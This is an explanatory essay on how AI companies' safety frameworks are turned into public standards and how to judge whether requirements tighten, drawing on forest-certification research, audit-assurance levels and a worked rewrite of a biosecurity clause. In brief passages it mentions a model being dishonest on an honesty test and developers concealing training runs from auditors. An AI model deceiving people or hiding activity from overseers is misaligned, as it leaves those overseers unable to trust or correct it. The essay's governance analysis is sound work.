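# How AI Companies' Safety Frameworks Become Public Standards, and Whether the Requirements Rise

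## What is a company's AI safety framework, and when does it become a public standard?

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with making a biological weapon and automated attacks on a power grid. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. No law required the earliest frameworks, and the companies chose what to put in them. Governments, standards bodies and civil society groups have since begun to turn the contents into public standards. A public standard is a common set of requirements that a body other than a single company publishes and maintains, and that anyone can use to judge any company. It is not yet clear whether the requirements get stricter or laxer when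 this happens, and the answer depends partly on what kind of public rule the framework becomes.

Companies' frameworks first appeared in late 2023, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic published the first in September, and OpenAI had one by the end of the year. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had proposed the idea. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) on 27 October, days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. It listed nine processes. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", was close to Anthropic's scheme. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, and prepare to pause if those safeguards were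 not in place. Six others repeated what leading companies had already promised that July. The government called the list a potential menu and wrote that it should not be read as policy that companies must enact. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed ones. Four more companies signed the commitments later.

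### What a framework contains

These frameworks follow what the Forum calls "if-then" logic. A capability threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

The later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of these documents, covering the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR found nine recurring elements and counted how many of the twelve contain each.

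| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To act at stated levels of dangerous ability | 9 |
| Security of model weights | To protect the files that make up the trained model from theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | To train refusals, monitor use or limit access | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To withhold a model while safeguards are inadequate | 9 |
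| Conditions for halting development | To stop training while safeguards are inadequate | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test for everything the model can do, with refusals out of the way | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | To test at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | To name who decides, and who reviews or hears about it | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the framework from time to time | 12 |

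The element that the fewest companies include is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will do badly on a test about nerve agents, but a thief with a copy of the weights could train the refusals away. A company that tests only the version that refuses may wrongly conclude that its model is below a capability threshold. By METR's count, two of the nine companies with capability thresholds, Magic and xAI, have no commitment on elicitation.

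METR counts a framework as having an element even if the commitment is weak. It includes NVIDIA among the eight companies with conditions for halting development because of a phrase about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Microsoft's clause is much firmer. If the company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. The passages METR quotes for OpenAI's conditions on halting deployment include one that leaves the go/no-go decision, and the acceptance of any remaining risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks. The comparison of the twelve frameworks is also partly out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the version METR compared. METR's index, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.1.

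The frameworks broadly agree on which risks to cover. Eleven of the twelve name biological or chemical weapons, and most also name cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could speed up every other danger. The exception is Cohere, whose framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. The Forum offers four criteria for including a risk in a framework: the model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow; the harm would be severe and widespread; there is a credible path to it; and it could happen too fast, or be too permanent, for a response afterwards.

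OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

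OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, may meet the Critical threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also announced that it was rewriting the framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite after it had the evidence about Astra.

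### Why this is not yet a standard

In the Astra case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, assessed the model against it, chose which training to stop, and began changing the framework. None of this is evidence of bad faith, and pausing training is presumably expensive. But an outsider who thought OpenAI had stopped too little training could appeal only to OpenAI's own framework, which the company was about to replace.

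Each company also chooses which risks its framework covers and where to set the thresholds. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), while the version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR compared later that year has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies may have had good reasons, but neither had to satisfy a common text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes the company made to two of its own thresholds, for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

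Companies also judge for themselves whether they have met their safety goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching the combined success of all the outside participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting weaknesses) at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with its own bounties, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. That may well be right, but Anthropic set the target, designed the comparison and announced the result. Some frameworks bring in outsiders, though on the company's terms. OpenAI's provides for third-party evaluation where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and when it is "available and feasible". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the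 company had followed its procedures.

All twelve frameworks let the company change the text. This is sensible in a field that moves this fast, but it means that the promise lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi observed that Anthropic's version 3.0 rests entirely on trust, since the company can change the contents at any time. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

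The British government's 2023 paper had already proposed part of the remedy, which was to base thresholds on observations so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information" would agree on whether a model had met them. The phrase "reasonably hardened targets" probably fails that test. xAI's framework comes closer, because it allows a model's release only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. However, the questions are xAI's internal benchmark, so outside observers do not have the same information. A precise threshold can also be lenient. The same framework accepts a model that is dishonest in just under half of the cases on a public honesty test.

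### The forms that a public version can take

Public versions differ in legal force. The weakest is a government-brokered pledge, in which companies sign a common text and the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. The pledge signed in Seoul is the standard example. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in China, where seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance.

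A technical standard is a document from a standards body with requirements concrete enough for someone to check. Most international ones are consensus standards, which the body adopts only when no important affected group maintains its opposition on a substantive point. Following a standard is normally optional. China's GB/T 45654-2025, for example, is "recommended" but detailed, with 31 categories of risk and specific criteria for testing generative AI services before release.

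A technical standard commonly gains legal effect in one of two ways. In the European Union, the Commission may ask the official European standards bodies for a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company complies with the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The company may choose another route, but it must then show that it complies. Alternatively, a legislature or regulator may incorporate a standard by citing it in a binding rule, which makes the standard compulsory. Such rules often cite a particular edition, in which case a stricter later edition is not binding until the regulator updates the reference.

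Under co-regulation a law sets the duties and a negotiated code spells out how to meet them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, of July 2025, is the main example for severe risks. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs may use the code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act, while one that does not must demonstrate as much by other means. (The ranking is a little untidy here. Under the Act the code serves this purpose only until a harmonised standard is available, and the presumption of conformity belongs to the harmonised standard.)

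Statutes are the highest level of public standard. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement.

The California law is binding, but it demands less of a framework's content than the European code, which is voluntary. The law requires a company to have a framework, follow it, and describe how it defines its capability thresholds, but leaves the company to define them. Signatories to the European code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also consider harmful manipulation, the risk that OpenAI had dropped, and may proceed only if they determine the risks to be acceptable. But they still draw the tiers themselves. Both texts therefore fall between a company's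 policy and a full public standard, and companies have begun to keep two sets of documents. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with the California law and the European code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### The framework as a prototype for regulation

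Some of the people who promoted frameworks saw them from the start as drafts of public standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published two months before Anthropic's first policy, called self-regulation an important first step but argued that it was unlikely to be enough. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted companies, public authorities, civil society and independent experts to develop safety standards together and revise them quickly enough to keep up with the technology. They also thought that compliance would need government backing, perhaps through a supervisor with the power to punish or through licences.

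In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called the rules in company frameworks "if-then commitments." If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Companies could test these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could later adopt the ones that worked. This approach is attractive because nobody knew in 2023 which dangerous abilities anyone could reliably test for or what the safeguards would cost, and a company can revise a bad rule much faster than a parliament can.

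Anthropic had also hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws. In February 2026 it wrote, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, that this had happened only in part. Other companies did write frameworks, and California and New York put the idea into law. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that China make frameworks compulsory too. But the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in February that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required.

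Companies whose safety frameworks become prototypes for regulation may write requirements they can comfortably meet. The Frontier Model Forum describes one way this could happen unintentionally. A company can measure a model's risk against a fixed historical baseline, or it can count only the risk the model adds to what is already on the market, a baseline that moves as new models are released. The fixed baseline may hold a careful company back while others race ahead. With the moving baseline, each release makes the next look less dangerous, which the Forum warns can lead to "risk creep". A regulator that adopted the moving baseline would have the same problem.

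Karnofsky has since changed his mind about part of the scheme. He argued for version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which drops many earlier commitments, and according to thezvi he now thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. The new version also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Legislators may find the recommendations useful, but Anthropic has not promised to follow them on its own, so legislators who adopt them cannot assume that any company has tried them.

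## How can one tell whether a standard has become stricter?

People who read the same two versions of a rule often disagree about which is stricter. Some have a stake in the answer, but much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things. Forest certification is a good example. A landowner agrees to manage a forest by a written standard, independent auditors check compliance, and buyers can then insist on certified wood. Two programmes compete in the United States. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and the national industry association, the American Forest & Paper Association, founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a more industry-friendly alternative. Together they cover about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland.

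Researchers have described these two programmes differently. A theory from 2004 predicted that they would "converge, but never meet". *What Is the Evidence for Changes in Eco-Labeling Requirements?* (Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore, 2015) found instead that both were becoming stricter. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* calls them very similar in many ways. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) found that both had converged with international agreements on sustainable forestry.

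Most of these descriptions can be true at once. Kadam, for instance, compared the general principles and criteria in the programmes' standards, but not the national documents, which contain the detailed indicators. Two standards can both require care when logging near streams but differ greatly on how close to the water a company may cut.

### Scope, prescriptiveness and performance level

*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) examines why researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether standards become stricter, and finds that they used "stringency" to mean three different things. Scope is the range of issues a standard addresses. Prescriptiveness is the share of those issues on which it sets a mandatory, specific requirement. Performance level is how demanding a given requirement is.

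Logging beside streams is within a forestry standard's scope if the standard mentions it at all. The standard is prescriptive on that issue if it requires companies to leave a strip of trees standing along the bank. The required width of the strip is the performance level.

Each of these can change without the others. *Differences that 'matter'?* (McDermott, Cashore and Noah, 2008) compared the rules for these strips. The FSC's standard for British Columbia had numerical limits, the most restrictive in the comparison. Its standard for the American Southeast, like the SFI's, had no numbers of its own. It deferred to each state's guidelines but made them mandatory. For a certified landowner there, the recommended width became a requirement but did not change, so the rules became more prescriptive while the performance level stayed the same. The Canadian Standards Association's rules, which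 concern management systems, had no substantive prescriptions about the strips. California's law is somewhat similar, since it leaves capability thresholds to the companies.

Performance level is the hardest of the three to compare and probably the most important. *Setting the Bar* (McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski, 2009) compares forest rules in 47 jurisdictions because, it argues, research on broad policy goals overlooks the specific settings that determine what happens in practice. Similarly, two AI standards may both require a company to protect its model weights, but one may require protection against petty criminals and the other against a foreign intelligence service.

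On any one of these measures, an observer can check whether each programme became stricter or laxer and whether the gap between them changed. If neither programme changes, Judge-Lord and colleagues call this an equilibrium. If both become stricter, people call it ratcheting up; if both become laxer, it is a race to the bottom. The programmes converge if the gap narrows and diverge if it widens, whichever direction they move. They can converge because the stricter one weakened its requirements, and they can diverge while both become stricter.

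### Two forest programmes from 2008 to 2016

Judge-Lord and his co-authors then applied the scheme to the FSC's American standard and the SFI. They took 48 social and environmental issues from a report for the US Green Building Council and followed both programmes on each issue from 2008 to 2016. For every issue, they asked whether the programme addressed it, whether it set a prescriptive requirement, and what the requirement demanded. They added up the answers to the first two questions to measure each programme's scope and prescriptiveness. This is a lot of work, as they admit, but a researcher who looks only at a few prominent issues cannot measure scope.

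The FSC and SFI covered much the same issues throughout, and neither changed its coverage significantly. Both began regulating carbon emissions in 2010, though it is unclear whether one was reacting to the other or both were reacting to something else. The SFI often had language similar to the FSC's but without the mandatory performance thresholds, which are the costly part. Anyone who compared only the lists of topics would have thought the two standards were roughly equivalent.

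Both programmes became more prescriptive, but the FSC did so more than the SFI, a pattern Judge-Lord and colleagues call "upwardly divergent". The FSC's American standard had far more requirements than the earlier template, while the SFI added requirements more slowly through a series of smaller revisions. The 2015 finding that both programmes were ratcheting up was right, but it left out the widening gap between them.

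The researchers give no overall result for performance levels. A few settings can be compared in numbers, such as the largest area that a company may clear of trees at one time. Most can only be compared in words, and there is no sensible way to combine the size of a clearing and the terms on which a company consults indigenous peoples in one score. According to a draft comparison that the researchers prepared for a talk, companies under the FSC's standard normally map old-growth forest as conservation forest, whereas the SFI asks them to support and take part in conservation programmes.

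The researchers also found that the requirements the FSC added were more likely to impose costs on companies than those the SFI added, many of which may even benefit the companies. Counting requirements misses this difference, because it gives a useful training course the same weight as a ban on felling. The same problem arises with AI, where a rule that companies must publish a safety framework costs little to a company that already publishes one.

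The study covers two programmes in one country, and both may have changed in the ten years since it ended. FSC (2026) published a revised American standard that took effect on 1 April 2026. Such a change can be dated in more than one way. The FSC's committee approved the text in July 2025, and companies have 18 months from April 2026 to make the transition, so the new requirements may not bind all of them until October 2027. An earlier edition from the FSC also requires certificate holders to comply with separate policies on matters such as disputes and exemptions from requirements, so a researcher who compares only the main documents could miss a loophole or a tightening in one of the others.

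### Assurance as a fourth measure

Judge-Lord and his co-authors studied only written requirements, deliberately leaving out how rigorous the audits were and what happened to companies that broke the rules. For AI this would be a serious omission. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing its evaluation results, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Assurance, meaning the checks and consequences behind a standard, is therefore needed as a fourth measure. Other comparisons have started to include it. *Sustainability Certifications as Strategic Tools* (Turzo, 2026) proposes a method for comparing certification standards that has separate checks on audit mechanisms and enforcement provisions.

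*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed scale for AI, with four levels of audit. The levels differ in how much the auditors can see and how much they must rely on what the company tells them.

| Level of assurance | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
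| Moderate | Months at least | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment; compromised hardware supplies |
| Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

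The same requirement can be much stricter at one level of assurance than at another. Suppose a standard requires a company to follow its own procedure before it releases a model. With limited assurance, auditors read the procedure and interview key staff about who reports to whom. With moderate assurance, they check the decision records for the release and rerun a sample of the company's tests. Under limited assurance, the company could break the rule with little risk of being caught.

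Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for the most capable AI systems and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible, so no standard could yet score very well on this measure, whatever it required. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, run from about $300,000 for a limited audit to several million dollars a year for the highest levels.

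An audit also needs consequences. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but according to Stelling and colleagues it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The framework's wording also matters. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments. Those passages still covered the same topics, so their scope hardly changed, but their prescriptiveness fell. Assurance also fell, because an auditor cannot find a company in breach of a sentence about what it may do.

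### An invented example

A hypothetical standards body lists ten issues that a standard for AI developers might address, from securing model weights to reporting serious incidents. Version 1 of its standard addresses eight of the ten issues and sets mandatory, specific requirements on six. Version 2 addresses all ten but has mandatory requirements on only four. Version 2 also shortens the deadline for reporting an incident and brings in an outside auditor.

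| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 8 of 10 issues (80%) | 10 of 10 issues (100%) | Up |
| Prescriptiveness | 6 of 8 issues addressed (75%) | 4 of 10 issues addressed (40%) | Down |
| Performance level, incident reporting | Within 15 days | Within 3 days | Up |
| Assurance | The company's own statement | A yearly outside audit | Up |

The standards body could truthfully announce that its new standard is more comprehensive, even though a third of the mandatory requirements are gone, as a critic could point out. Counting three measures that rose and one that fell doesn't settle whether the standard became stricter, because that depends on which requirements were dropped. If version 2 dropped the requirement to secure model weights, faster incident reporting would hardly make up for it. If it dropped two requirements that every company already met, version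 2 is probably stricter in practice.

Percentages can also mislead. If version 2 had kept all six mandatory requirements and added optional advice on the two new issues, prescriptiveness would have fallen from 75% to 60%, even though companies would still have had to meet the same requirements. Giving the number of mandatory requirements alongside the share helps avoid this problem. In the original example both fell, so companies did have fewer binding requirements.

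### The choice of baseline

Whether a public text is stricter also depends on what it is compared with: the best company's policy, the typical company's policy, what companies actually do, the previous draft, or no rule at all. These comparisons often give different answers.

Stelling and colleagues provide rough figures for the first two. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The criteria are deliberately aspirational, so the useful figures here are the differences between companies.

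A legal minimum can be much weaker than the leading companies' policies and still require more of the others. If a regulator set the minimum at 25% on this scale, the law would be weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies, but all ten of the other companies would have to do more. If the two leaders kept their policies and the rest rose to the minimum, the average score would go from about 19% to 26%.

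The leaders might instead cut their policies back to the minimum. The average would still rise, to 25%, even though the strongest policies had become weaker. If the leaders also have the most dangerous models, a fall from 34% to 25% at one of them could easily matter more than a large improvement at a company whose models are far behind. Anyone who defends a low minimum because it improves the weakest policies also needs to show that the leaders will stay above it.

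The "best company's policy" can mean the highest-scoring single policy or a combination of the best provisions from all twelve companies. Anthropic's policy scores 34%, while a policy that combined the best provision on each criterion would score 54%. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. A regulator who copied Anthropic's policy would therefore leave out much that other companies have already promised. The comparison also depends on the date. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and version 3.0 has since removed the company's commitment to pause on its own. The same public rule requiring such a pause would have had a counterpart in Anthropic's policy in 2025 but would have gone beyond it in 2026.

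These scores are crude because each one combines, in a single percentage, the measures that Judge-Lord and his co-authors separated. A company loses points both for not addressing an issue (scope) and for writing "may" instead of "will" (prescriptiveness). The scores barely measure performance level, since a company can do well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Other raters get different results because they include other evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the text of the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

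Comparing successive drafts of a standard, such as those of the European code of practice, answers the narrower question of who gained in the negotiations. A drafter who expects to bargain may start with high demands, so the final text can be much weaker than the first draft and still require more than any company already does.

Almost any binding requirement looks like progress when compared with no rule. But its effect depends on what people were already required to do. McDermott and colleagues found that forest standards covering several jurisdictions resembled an average of those governments' own rules, so the same text raised the requirements in some states and added nothing in others.

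What companies actually do is the best baseline for judging whether the public is safer, but it is also the hardest to observe. A requirement that xAI publish a model card would have added nothing to its written policy in July 2025, but would have gone beyond what the company did when it released Grok 4. Some companies may also take precautions they never write down, so a rule that is stricter than their published frameworks may not change what they do. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

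## What must change in a framework before a standards body can adopt it?

Companies write their frameworks in the first person. "We will apply stronger safeguards" is one company's promise about its own models, so a standards body has to rewrite it as a requirement for every developer.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards to see how much they differ. The standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 31000 describes how any organisation can manage risk, ISO/IEC 23894 applies that method to AI, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises committees on addressing safety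 in the standards they write.

### What each side lacks

The frameworks seldom define risk. OpenAI's refers to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and most of the others leave the definition implicit. There are several official definitions, so a drafter has to choose one. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company that wants to lead the market could count a delayed release as a risk under the first definition, but not under the second, which covers only harm.

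Companies also rarely explain why they set their thresholds where they did. Anthropic was among the most explicit of the five, writing that it had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Aviation uses a numerical limit, requiring that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying), while the frameworks' thresholds mostly describe scenarios to avoid. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether two thresholds at the same level, one for weapons and one for automated AI research, represent the same amount of risk.

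The largest gap is probably between test results and risk. Under ISO 31000, a company estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, then compares the estimate with criteria it set in advance. The frameworks mostly compare test results directly with a threshold, without estimating the risk. If a model answers 60% of the questions on a biology test correctly, a reader can't tell from the framework what that score implies about the chance of an attack, or how the company would combine it with other test results. The frameworks also tend to start from a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards describe a procedure for finding dangers not yet listed.

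The standards have different faults. They are abstract, and their writers had single-application AI systems in mind. A company that follows ISO 31000 starts with the context in which people will use its product, but a general-purpose model has no single context. The general standards do not explicitly cover serious incident reporting and rarely mention third-party testing. ISO/IEC 23894 contains few of the safeguards that AI companies use, such as misuse filters or staged release. Other standards describe specific techniques for finding hazards, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Researchers have barely explored whether these techniques work for frontier AI.

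Some of the gaps in the frameworks may only be gaps in what companies publish. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge several times that a company may have good internal reasons for a threshold, but a standards committee cannot adopt reasoning it has never seen. The memo recommends that future standards combine the specific mechanisms in the frameworks with the discipline of the older standards: define risk, justify each threshold, link it to severity and likelihood, and decide in advance what each result will lead to. The memo proposes no thresholds, so setting them, the hardest part of the drafting, still has to be done.

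### One clause, rewritten

Suppose a framework contains this clause: "if the model gives meaningful help towards a biological weapon, we will apply stronger safeguards". The clause and the new version below are illustrations, and their numbers are invented, but the situation is real. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models crossed companies' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections.

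The drafter first defines "meaningful help", which could otherwise mean almost anything. A model might count as giving meaningful help if it raises the share of novices who can complete an agreed series of laboratory steps by more than 10 percentage points, compared with novices who have only the tools available on 1 January 2024. The company then can't decide after seeing a result that the help was not meaningful, and the fixed date stops the baseline from moving whenever a rival releases a model. But no scientific finding favours 10 points over 5 or 20, and there are no records of AI-assisted biological attacks comparable to the accident records that aviation regulators can use to check their number. The definition also leaves out experts, whom a model may help in different ways.

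The definition needs a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common kinds. A company can compare the new model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of a model it already considers safe. It can test for one skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it can simulate the threat by having novices attempt a harmless version of the main steps with and without the model. The Forum leaves the choice to the developer and adds that any other method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions may be equally valid. This is sensible advice for a developer, but in a standard it would let a company pick the test it expected to pass. A drafter could allow the benchmark comparison only for models that score clearly below one that has already passed, and require the simulation, run with the model's refusals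 removed, for all others. Even the simulation only approximates the threat, because making the steps more realistic would make the test more dangerous.

The company must then supply evidence. The standard could require the full test protocol, the results of every run, including abandoned ones, and a statement of the statistical uncertainty. This would stop a company from submitting only its best results. It is harder to specify how much evidence is enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. But the paper calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make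 them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The decision rule can reverse the outcome. If 10 of 100 novices complete the steps without the model and 18 of another 100 complete them with it, the best estimate of the model's effect is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 17.5.

| Safeguards apply if | Result in the example | Who benefits from a small, imprecise test |
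|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above zero | No safeguards | The company |
| The best estimate is above 10 points | No safeguards | Nobody consistently |
| The top of the interval is above 10 points | Safeguards | The public |

Under the first rule, a company can pass by testing too few people to find anything. The third gives it a reason to pay for a larger test, which would narrow the interval. Getting the margin down to 5 points either way would take about 365 people in each group. The choice between the rules determines who bears the risk when the evidence is uncertain, and a committee can make that choice before the science is settled.

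"Stronger safeguards" needs the same treatment. A Frontier Model Forum report describes the main options, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and their known limitations. A standard could list the acceptable options in an annex. Guide 51 also includes a step that few frameworks contain, evaluating the risk again once the safeguards are in place. Without this step, a company could comply by adding a safeguard that does not work.

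A deadline also removes a company's discretion over when to act. The original clause would allow a company to test a model in March and add the safeguards in June. Setting the deadline at the model's release would still permit months of use inside the company first, so a stricter version would set it before employees use the model for practical work. Whatever the deadline, the test result may become outdated, because users find new ways of getting more out of a model after its release. A committee can only guess how often the company should repeat the test.

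Finally, someone outside the company has to confirm the result. An internal audit team can check that staff followed the procedure, but it still works for the company. If an independent assessor can see the raw data and rerun part of the test, the company's reading of the result matters much less. Some uncertainty remains, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether the laboratory steps were realistic. The finished clause might read as follows.

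> The developer shall test each model, with refusals removed, before employees use it for practical work and every six months after release. A model that scores clearly below an already cleared model is exempt. The test shall compare the success rates, on the steps in Annex A, of novices who have the model and novices who have only the tools available on 1 January 2024. If the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the difference exceeds 10 percentage points, the developer shall apply safeguards from Annex B and repeat the test with them in place. If the upper bound still exceeds 10 points, the developer shall not use or release the model. For a model already in use, the developer shall apply the safeguards within 14 days or withdraw the model. The developer shall give all results to an assessor appointed by the standards body, and shall not proceed until the assessor has confirmed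 them.

In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain only guidance. A committee could weaken the finished clause without changing the 10 points, either by replacing "shall" with "should" or by letting the developer appoint the assessor.

### How a committee makes a standard

ISO's members, which vote on its standards, are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution and the American National Standards Institute. A typical ISO standard passes through the following stages.

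| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another authorised organisation proposes a standard | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, with at least four or five countries naming experts |
| Working draft | Experts from those countries write the text | Agreement in the working group |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments and the experts revise (a committee can skip this stage) | Consensus in the committee |
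| Enquiry draft | All ISO members can vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | Members vote yes or no (ISO can skip this if the enquiry raised no technical changes) | The same two thresholds |
| Review | The committee keeps, revises or withdraws the standard | A majority of the committee's participating members that vote |

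A standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication. ISO then reviews its standards every five years, and IEC does so every three to twelve years, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

Under these rules, a minority of eight can block an enquiry draft when thirty countries vote. The experts who write the text mostly come from companies, consultancies, universities and government agencies, and their employers normally pay for their time and travel. A large AI developer can easily afford to send someone to every meeting for three years, but a small civil society group usually cannot. European law requires European standards bodies to help consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part, although the national bodies still hold the votes.

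Such a committee would have difficulty with the laboratory test in the illustration. Few members would have the biological expertise to judge Annex A, and those who did might not be allowed to discuss it in an international meeting. Each developer would also know how its own models perform on similar tests, information the other delegates would lack when choosing the number.

### Where the work on frontier AI stands

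ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. In 2023 it published ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, the second of which covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole. Neither standard contains a capability threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, February 2026) found that most risk management standards for AI still dated from the period of narrow systems.

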